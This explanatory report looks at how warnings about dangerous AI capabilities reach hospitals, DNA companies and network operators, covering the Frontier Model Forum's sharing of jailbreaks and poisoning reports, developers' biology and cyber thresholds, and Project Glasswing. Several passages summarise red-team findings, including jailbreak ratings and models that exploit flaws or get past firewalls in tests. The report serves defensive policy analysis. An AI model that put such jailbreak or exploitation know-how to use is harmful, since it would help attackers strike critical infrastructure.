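The 2015 law is suited to written exchanges of technical data. Companies and officials had the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), created in 2006, for open-ended conversation. Its protections let executives from competing firms discuss incidents and weaknesses as a group with less fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. A capability warning often needs that sort of meeting because assessing the danger requires both the developer's knowledge of the model and the operators' knowledge of their equipment.

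The Department of Homeland Security abolished CIPAC in early 2025. Its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived in July 2026, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Andersen had said in February that the new framework would allow working groups on particular topics and give a voice to operators that had no clear place in the old one. Both changes could help AI developers, which don't belong to any traditional infrastructure sector. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that he expected the government to eventually designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure. He considered it an open question whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on CIPAC.

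The new charter omits CIPAC's liability protections, the feature industry had valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, objected that executives had relied on those protections to speak candidly, and said the government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents. Officials' closest response appears to be their support for renewing the 2015 law. Renewal would only partly address his objection, since much of what executives say in a frank meeting is neither a threat indicator nor a defensive measure.

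## The Frontier Model Forum's agreement among developers

In March 2025, six AI companies agreed on terms for telling one another about dangerous abilities in their models, attacks on those models and ways around their safeguards. They share this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit that works on AI safety and security. Unlike CISA's checklist, the agreement has a category for what a model can do. But it includes only developers, so one developer can warn another without any hospital or bank finding out.

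### What members can share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all six signed the agreement. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) explains that an executive from each company sits on the board and that members must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so a hospital or water utility could not join.

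The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in AI models or their safeguards. They include jailbreaks (techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should block) and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them. Members can share details of the attackers, their methods and the traces they leave.
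- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and acting autonomously.

Only the third category includes capability warnings. The vulnerability category covers only flaws in AI models, so a flaw in Firefox or a hospital's server would not count.

Sharing is voluntary, so a member that discovers a dangerous ability can keep it to itself. Rivals who exchange information risk accusations of collusion, and test results can reveal trade secrets. The Forum spent about a year working with the companies' lawyers and technical experts on the agreement's scope and legal protections. It says its legal and technical arrangements allow confidential exchange while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law, but it has explained little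 about how they work. The limits on membership, subject matter and use presumably help by making safety discussions less likely to turn to prices or product plans.

### A warning about hospitals

Suppose one member's testers find that its new model can plan an attack that would shut down patient records at several hospitals at once. This would count as a capability of concern, and the company could tell the other five members. They could use the information only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The right-hand column applies each purpose to this invented case.

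| Permitted use | What another member could do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build profiles of criminal groups likely to attempt such an attack |
| Safe development of models | Train its model on artificial examples so that it refuses to help |
| Incident response | Decide in advance what to do if a user starts preparing an attack |
| Model evaluations | Test whether its own model has the same ability |
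| Safeguards | Strengthen its filters against the prompts that produced the plan |
| Safety research | Develop a better test that independent evaluators could run |
| Safety guidance | Change its internal rules for releasing such a model |
| Monitoring and detection | Watch for accounts making similar requests |
| Vulnerability assessments | Look for the weaknesses in its own systems and repair them |

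These measures would help hospitals by making five more companies' models harder to misuse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might be able to do more, because many hospitals use their software and cloud services. However, it is unclear whether "own systems" includes products that customers run. The measures would not help a hospital whose weak point is an old server from another supplier. Better safeguards at six companies also would not protect a hospital from someone using another developer's open-weight model.

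The agreement provides no way to warn the hospital, because the Forum restricted sharing to its members and the permitted uses do not include warning outsiders. The developer that found the ability would have to use a separate channel. Many developers have voluntary arrangements with the US government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Forum's executive director (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The center could inform the Department of Health and Human Services, which could inform Health-ISAC, which could then alert its member hospitals. The developer could also call Health-ISAC directly.

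The other five companies would have less freedom to pass the warning on. If one of them tested its own model and found the same ability, it would have its own result to report. But the Forum has not explained whether a member could tell the government about the result of a test it ran only because of another member's warning.

### Results of the first year

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information under the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests about hacking or biology that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. In May, the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

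The Forum has not published how many warnings members exchanged, when they sent them, or what anyone changed as a result. It also hasn't given an example of one member telling another about a dangerous capability. Its examples of shared material mostly concern flaws and safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how much information members have shared about dangerous capabilities, the category that matters most to defenders.

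Claude Mythos Preview would be an obvious test of the agreement. Anthropic gave its staff access to the model six weeks before announcing it, and the Forum has not said whether Anthropic used the agreement to warn other members during that time.

There is good reason to keep some of this secret, since attackers could learn what to try from a detailed account of a new ability. Publishing only totals and delays would reveal much less. The Forum could say, for instance, that members had sent eight capability warnings in a year, typically three weeks after the discovery. Outsiders could then judge whether warnings travel quickly enough, without learning what they contained.

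In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, the unauthorized copying of a model through its answers. Preventing such copying would give hospitals more lead time, but not information about what to prepare for.

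### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange in which participants learn from one another before anything goes wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it.

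In the hospital example, telling other developers about the model's ability is information sharing. If criminals used the model to attack a hospital, the developer might have to notify a state government, which would be incident reporting. Blocking the criminals' accounts and fixing the failed safeguards would be part of the response. The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at the US standards agency NIST in May that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

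The Forum has practical reasons for keeping these activities separate. If joining a discussion could trigger a legal duty to report, companies would say less. If the deadline for a report is set as though the company already knows the cause, the report will probably be unreliable. A duty to report also does not give the recipient the staff or skills to act.

The Forum thinks voluntary channels are better suited than incident reports to near misses and early signs of danger, which would include capability warnings. It also describes information sharing that goes well beyond its own agreement and includes researchers, governments and civil society. One example it gives is a developer briefing an agency on a "novel capability".

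### The case for keeping the scope narrow

The Forum argues that companies will keep sharing only if they trust the arrangement. They may stop if they think that sharing could lead to a penalty, help a competitor or expose them to a lawsuit. Clear categories also bring together the staff who can fix a problem and spare them many irrelevant messages. The Forum started with its members because they were the companies "most directly engaged in building the technical solutions" to these risks.

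This argument is convincing for jailbreaks, because the people who can repair a model's safeguards work at AI companies, and a wider audience would mainly create more opportunities for leaks. It is much weaker for capabilities of concern. An AI company can make its model refuse to plan an attack on a hospital, but only the hospital and its suppliers can make the hospital's systems harder to attack.

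The Forum warns in its brief that a vague mandate can leave the people who most need information without it, because nobody has the job of receiving or acting on it. The agreement leaves hospitals in this position, but because its mandate is narrow rather than vague. Meserole told Congress that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government were especially exposed to AI-powered attacks. At the same hearing, he said that developments experts had expected had caught policymakers off guard three times in three or four years (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

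Meserole proposes strengthening existing channels. He thinks the Forum, the developers' arrangements with government and the ISACs complement one another, and that building on trusted relationships will be faster than creating new institutions. This seems right, but someone still has to pass a warning from one channel to the next. The Forum could make that routine by sending Health-ISAC a short notice of what kind of attack to expect and how soon, while keeping test results among its members.

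In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed three tiers for reporting the results of biological safety tests, with some results going to the public, some to trusted experts and some staying within the company. A similar scheme for hacking would let developers warn hospitals about a danger without giving them, or anyone who broke into their email, instructions for an attack.

### How antitrust law limits the discussion

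Meserole told the hearing that, even within the Forum, antitrust concerns had required "a fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to detect distillation, and that members had not discussed how to counter it. He said the gap between leading US models and comparable foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months. On those figures, caution about distillation could leave defenders with less time.

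In-house lawyers cannot easily clear researchers to contact their counterparts at rival companies, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. A company can ask for advice on a specific plan, but it often waits months for an answer, and defenders would lose much of their lead time in the meantime.

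A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would protect companies that share information in good faith about certain AI risks, including weapons and serious dangers to infrastructure. Just Security's contributors support the bill and had developed their own proposal a year earlier. In September, Gold (2026) reported that senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, questions whether companies need one, arguing that they already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law was enough.

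Confidentiality and liability are more plausible reasons than antitrust law for leaving out hospitals. A hospital does not compete with OpenAI or Google, so warning it about a model's abilities raises much less antitrust concern than a private conversation between those two companies would.

### Plans to add developers and governments

In February 2026 the Forum said it would try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also planned to build channels with governments where needed, and to share tools too sensitive to publish. As of May, it still described sharing with governments as something to "explore".

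By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a new signatory or a government channel under the agreement. According to Just Security, the Forum's members as of August did not include SpaceX's AI business or any startups. The six members also include none of the Chinese companies that make the leading open-weight models. Adding developers would help the Forum learn of dangerous abilities sooner, but hospitals would benefit only if someone passed the warnings on to them.

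The Forum continues to produce work for the wider security community. In November it published a method for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities, and it is accepting comments until December 21, according to its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The ratings combine how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easily someone could discover and use it. This should help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first. A hospital could learn from a high rating that a model's safeguards had failed badly, but it would still have to work out which of its own systems were at risk.

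Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Better testing could uncover more of a model's dangerous abilities before release, but the reported plans do not include warning the organizations that attackers might target.

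## Public forecasts and precautionary thresholds for biological and cyber risk

AI developers also issue public warnings. When Anthropic or OpenAI decides that a model may be dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, it publishes the decision, and a hospital or a DNA synthesis company can read it the same day. These announcements reach far more people than messages shared within the Frontier Model Forum, but they contain less detail because the companies leave out whatever might help an attacker.

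### How a test result becomes a public signal

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework. For biology, both companies ask how much a model could help someone with only basic training. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives its threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic science background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's High level is similar but covers only biological and chemical threats.

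Before a release, the company's staff and outside experts run tests related to the threshold. Some tests have two cutoff scores. On Anthropic's long virology tasks, for example, a score below 50% suggests the model is under the threshold, a score above 80% suggests it is over, and a score in between requires more testing. Company leaders then weigh all the results, decide which safeguards to apply, and describe both in the model's system card.

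Tests often don't settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's policy requires the stronger safeguards unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, and OpenAI has made the same choice in practice. This is a precautionary designation, meaning the developer treats a model as over the threshold because it cannot rule that out. Defenders therefore can't take such an announcement as proof that the model can help build a weapon.

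### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it launched Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). They included tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block help with biological weapons. In February, when it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had acknowledged that models in the near future might need these protections.

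The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group using Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42%, and the group using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only score. Every participant made critical errors.

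Anthropic considered an increase of up to 2.8 times acceptable and one of 5 times or more a significant added risk. Opus 4's increase of 2.5 times was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. The trial could not have shown a fivefold increase, because even a perfect plan would have scored only four times the internet group's average. The 2.5 figure is also a rough estimate because the groups were so small.

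Other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 83% on one virology task, above the upper mark, and 72% on another, between the two marks. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well below the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's biosecurity staff found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers.

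Anthropic said it did not know whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections and might remove them later. It was also unsure how much practical laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, and how far gains in a written test carry over to the real world. Press coverage emphasized the danger. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* began with the chief scientist's view that the newest models might help terrorists engineer a pandemic.

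### OpenAI's biology forecast and ChatGPT agent

On June 18, 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach its High capability level in biology. Its best model at the time, o3, was still below that level. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges that the company's assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and could not definitively predict misuse.

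The first High designation came 29 days later, on July 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. It applied to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and run code. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and the company thought several small improvements could together push a model over it. Experts interviewed for the 2024 clearinghouse proposal had worried that a reporting system would miss this sort of gradual change.

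In the tests, the agent improved mainly where searching the web helped. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on finding obscure publications. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison somewhat favored the agent. On a separate virology test, the agent did no better than earlier models. Seven experts who spent three to five hours with an unrestricted version thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience. They also found that it made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced attacker's work and thousands of dollars.

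OpenAI also had contractors with science backgrounds outside biology take quizzes on making two biological agents. Average scores were 45% without ChatGPT agent and 51% with it for one biological agent, and 38% without it and 37% with it for the other. These results suggest that the tool had no large effect, but a small one could have gone undetected. The contractors used the product with its safeguards on, so their scores provide little evidence of what an attacker could do after getting around those safeguards.

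Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who could not "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without the new protections.

### How well the tests measure the danger

Few developers had tested the effect on people. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) examined seven companies in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with such a trial. A written plan also falls far short of a working weapon. Ho and Berg (2025) took up this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a few weeks after the Opus 4 launch.

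Anthropic had little laboratory evidence. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but Anthropic reported that both groups did surprisingly well. It took this as a hint that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many experts believe. The pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to establish that, and Anthropic was helping to fund a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum.

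The evidence justified precautions at the two companies, because filters are a small burden compared with a pandemic. It was a much weaker reason for a health agency to move money from other programs. Anthropic described AI-assisted biological attacks as a low-probability, high-impact risk and said its staff disagreed about how large it was.

### OpenAI's cyber forecast and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI gave more notice about hacking. In November 2025, it predicted in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that models would cross its High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". On December 10, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. As evidence, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that success in capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In these challenges,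 the player must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

The next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, still fell short, according to OpenAI. On February 5, 2026, 57 days after the December forecast, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. The decision rested on three tests, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026):

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
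|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About the same | About the same |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Multi-step attacks on simulated networks (15 scenarios) | 53% | 80% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI cautioned that passing was necessary but not sufficient for the High threshold. A simulated network counted as beaten if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts, and the networks had fewer defenses and distractions than real ones. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed none of the most realistic multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called High a "conservative deployment posture".

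A defender could easily have missed these reservations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that this was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), while OpenAI wrote in the system card that it could not be certain the model reached that level. The definition of High also changed. In December it included models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. By February it referred to automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. An operator would prepare differently for skilled criminals with a better assistant than for fully automated attacks.

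### From High to Critical

OpenAI's next cyber warning concerned a higher level, Critical. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 7, 2026, that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in its unreleased Astra model and was pausing some work on it. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

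This classification was a finding rather than a precaution, and the evidence was more concrete. In expert-led testing, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI had released the model by September 4, when Fadilpašić covered it in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026).

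The labels have changed less in biology. OpenAI has treated one model after another as High, including GPT-5's reasoning model in August 2025 and, in 2026, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biological research. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 under ASL-3, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. A defender learns little when another model gets the same label, because the label covers both models that the developer could not quite rule out as reaching the threshold and models that are far more capable.

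The test results show changes that the labels do not. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that people using Claude Mythos Preview in a 2026 virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. OpenAI also has a Critical level for biology, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, includes tests for it. If a model crossed that threshold, it would be the next clearly new public warning about biology.

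### How much notice defenders received

| Warning | Forecast or first notice | Designation | Release | Time from forecast to designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology, ASL-3 | February 2025 | May 22, 2025 | May 22, 2025 | About 3 months |
| OpenAI, biology, High | June 18, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | 29 days |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | December 10, 2025 | February 5, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | 57 days |
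| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | August 7, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | By September 4, 2026 | 25 days |

Three of the four designations came on the day of release, and the fourth came at most three days before. Almost all the advance notice therefore came from the forecasts, which were less specific than the designations.

If the safeguards worked, defenders had longer than the table suggests, because attackers would have had to wait for open-weight models to catch up. Adding a lag of four to seven months for hacking to the 57 days between OpenAI's December forecast and the release of GPT-5.3-Codex gives a lead time of roughly six to nine months. The same calculation for Astra gives five to eight months. The lag for biology could be quite different, so hacking tests are a poor guide to it. OpenAI warned in its June 2025 forecast that other organizations might not take the same precautions.

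### What a defender could do with an announcement

A public health agency would have found little to act on immediately. The announcements included no named pathogen and no estimate of how much more likely an attack had become. The High threshold refers to known threats, so an agency could check its existing plans for those before considering new ones. OpenAI also recommended better systems for detecting new pathogens early. An agency could not build such a system in 29 days, but it could use the forecast to argue for one in its next budget.

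DNA synthesis companies had more specific evidence from a test SecureBio ran for Anthropic, in which models had to design DNA fragments for ten pathogens that would both assemble correctly and get past the companies' screening. The 2025 models could do one or the other but never both, and in 2026 Mythos Preview still could not reliably do both. A company could conclude that its screening still provided some protection and that it should test that screening against the newest models.

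Anthropic doesn't publish some of its biology results and thresholds, though its outside testers receive the full assessment. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent had partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen by evading "a well-established governance mechanism", but it didn't name the mechanism, so a DNA company could not tell whether this meant its own screening. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, but OpenAI could have told DNA companies privately.

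Network operators got the most usable information. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the simulated attack that required it to avoid software that watches computers for suspicious behavior, but it defeated a firewall by finding a flaw in a network service and using the credentials it gained to change the firewall's rules. An operator who read the system card closely might therefore have prioritized monitoring and limiting what one stolen password can unlock. These are ordinary measures, and Jon Abbott of the security company ThreatAware responded to the December forecast by urging firms to get the basics right, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. His advice is sound, but operators had heard it many times, and a forecast alone doesn't give them more staff to follow it.

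### Meetings and changes that followed

The clearest changes were in the developers' own practices. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets verified security staff keep using abilities that the company restricts for others. It also offered Aardvark, a tool that finds and fixes software flaws, free to some open-source projects. But ordinary logged-in users also got the model's advanced hacking abilities that day by default, subject to monitoring, so defenders had no head start. Two months later, Anthropic gave defenders a head start by limiting Mythos Preview to selected organizations.

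In April 2026, more than two months after GPT-5.3-Codex became available, OpenAI published a cyber defense plan. OpenAI said the plan drew on conversations with security experts in federal and state government and at major companies. One of its five aims was better coordination between government and industry. The plan also proposed giving users different levels of access based on their identity, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).

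In biology, OpenAI used its June 2025 forecast to announce a July summit where government researchers and nonprofits would discuss the risks and how AI could speed up work on defenses. Axios also reported the summit in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI planned to give vetted biodefense researchers a less restricted version of ChatGPT agent. After ChatGPT agent launched, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explained the dangers to its readers in *Risky Business* and called the High designation a "significant step". The following June, OpenAI published *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan for biological resilience.

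These efforts depended on a company choosing whom to invite. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that biology needs a permanent channel between government and industry because it has none like those for cyber threats. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, points out that cyberattacks are common, so companies and officials have had plenty of practice sharing information about them. Biological attacks are rare, and much of what governments know about the people who might attempt them is secret. Under export controls, a developer that passes on sensitive findings about weapons could also face civil or criminal penalties, so its lawyers may consider it safer not to share them.

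Biology has some channels through Anthropic's and OpenAI's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. But these are voluntary arrangements with particular companies, and they are mainly for testing models. Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and company staff with security clearances would combine intelligence about attackers with evidence of what models can do. It would begin with biology, have legal protections for companies that share information in good faith, and keep that information away from regulators and police.

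The proposal is stronger on how developers and intelligence agencies would talk to each other than on how a warning would reach a laboratory or a DNA company. Few people at these labs and companies have security clearances. Hersman suggests preparing versions of reports without the most secret material, which would be the part of the center's output that most biological defenders could use. A DNA company would need to know, for instance, that models had begun to get past a certain kind of screening, but not which terrorist group was interested.

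## Project Glasswing: early access to Claude Mythos Preview for selected defenders

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program that let selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. Glasswing gave its members access to the dangerous model itself, whereas OpenAI had used its forecasts only to warn defenders that more dangerous models were coming.

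### What Anthropic knew and whom it told

In February, Anthropic began using an early version of the model to scan open-source software. By April it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three that maintainers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine.

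Anthropic withheld the details of unpatched flaws. For many of these flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check them against the hash and confirm that the company had them in April.

People outside the company learned of the model in stages. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) says that Fortune reported in March that Anthropic was testing the model, and that shares in security firms fell. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by the time of the announcement. Anthropic also said it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. It did not say when these began, so it is unclear how long before the public the government learned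 of the model.

### How access differs from a notice

After a notice that a new model can attack industrial equipment, the maker of a pump controller still has to work out whether its product is at risk. If its engineers have the model, they can run it on their own code and get a list of specific flaws, sometimes with a working attack that proves the flaw is real. They then don't have to judge whether an ambiguous test result matters to them. Many Glasswing partners also use the model to write the patches.

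Early access mainly helps organizations that control the code. A hospital could use it to test its own network but could not repair a supplier's software. Sharing access is also riskier than sharing a notice, as the leak on the day of the announcement showed.

For everyone outside the program, the announcement was an ordinary capability warning. Three security groups concluded in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who could use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them. Anthropic advised outsiders to install patches faster, require more than a password to log in, and keep detailed logs, but acknowledged that this advice was not new.

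### Who got access

The launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, and the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, as well as Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, which sell network or security products, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Starting with these organizations made sense because a fix to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it.

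Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security efforts through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, to help maintainers cope with the change. These donations were small compared with the credits, but the shortage of people to make repairs soon proved to be the main problem.

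Power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were poorly represented in the first group. On June 2, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in these sectors. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic and, for most of them, could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

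Eight weeks was a long wait because Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In mid-August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that was nearly as good at hacking as the leading closed models. The April partners had 18 weeks to prepare before that announcement, and the June group had at most 10.

Anthropic decided who could join. Organizations spent those two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In June the company was still working on a formal program to decide who would get its less restricted models, and had given no date for it.

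### Results after six weeks

Anthropic published its first results on May 22, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported that the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

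Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Palo Alto Networks' latest release included more than five times as many patches as usual, which suggests that at least some partners were fixing the flaws they found.

Anthropic gave more detail about its own scans of over 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. The table tracks the serious ones.

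| Step | Number by May 22 |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Flaws they confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Flaws they confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Serious flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking. Of the reported flaws checked, 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were both real and serious, so the model was better at finding flaws than at rating their severity. If the 62.4% rate held for the unchecked flaws, the scans would have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in total.

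The 530 reported flaws include some from outside the 1,094 confirmed ones, because some maintainers asked for reports before anyone had checked them. For those reports, Anthropic relied on the model's own rating. The company had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%. One of the repaired flaws was in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. The model had built an attack that could forge the certificates browsers use to recognize genuine websites, so a criminal could have run a convincing copy of a bank's site.

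### Why repair became the bottleneck

The model can scan a thousand projects, but people still have to reproduce each flaw it finds, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer then designs a patch, and users have to install it. According to Anthropic, serious flaws found by the model took an average of two weeks to patch.

Many open-source projects are maintained by volunteers, who were already being flooded with poor AI-generated reports before Glasswing began. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down to give them more time to design patches. Anthropic's policy was to publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, so a volunteer who received fifty reports at once might not be able to fix every flaw before it became public.

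Slower reporting also leaves flaws open longer to anyone else who finds them. Maintainers with time to fix a flaw would want the report immediately, but those who cannot fix it yet gain little from getting it earlier, so Anthropic had reason to agree on a pace with each project.

Anthropic gave two other explanations for the low number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90-day period, and some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. But the company accepted that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

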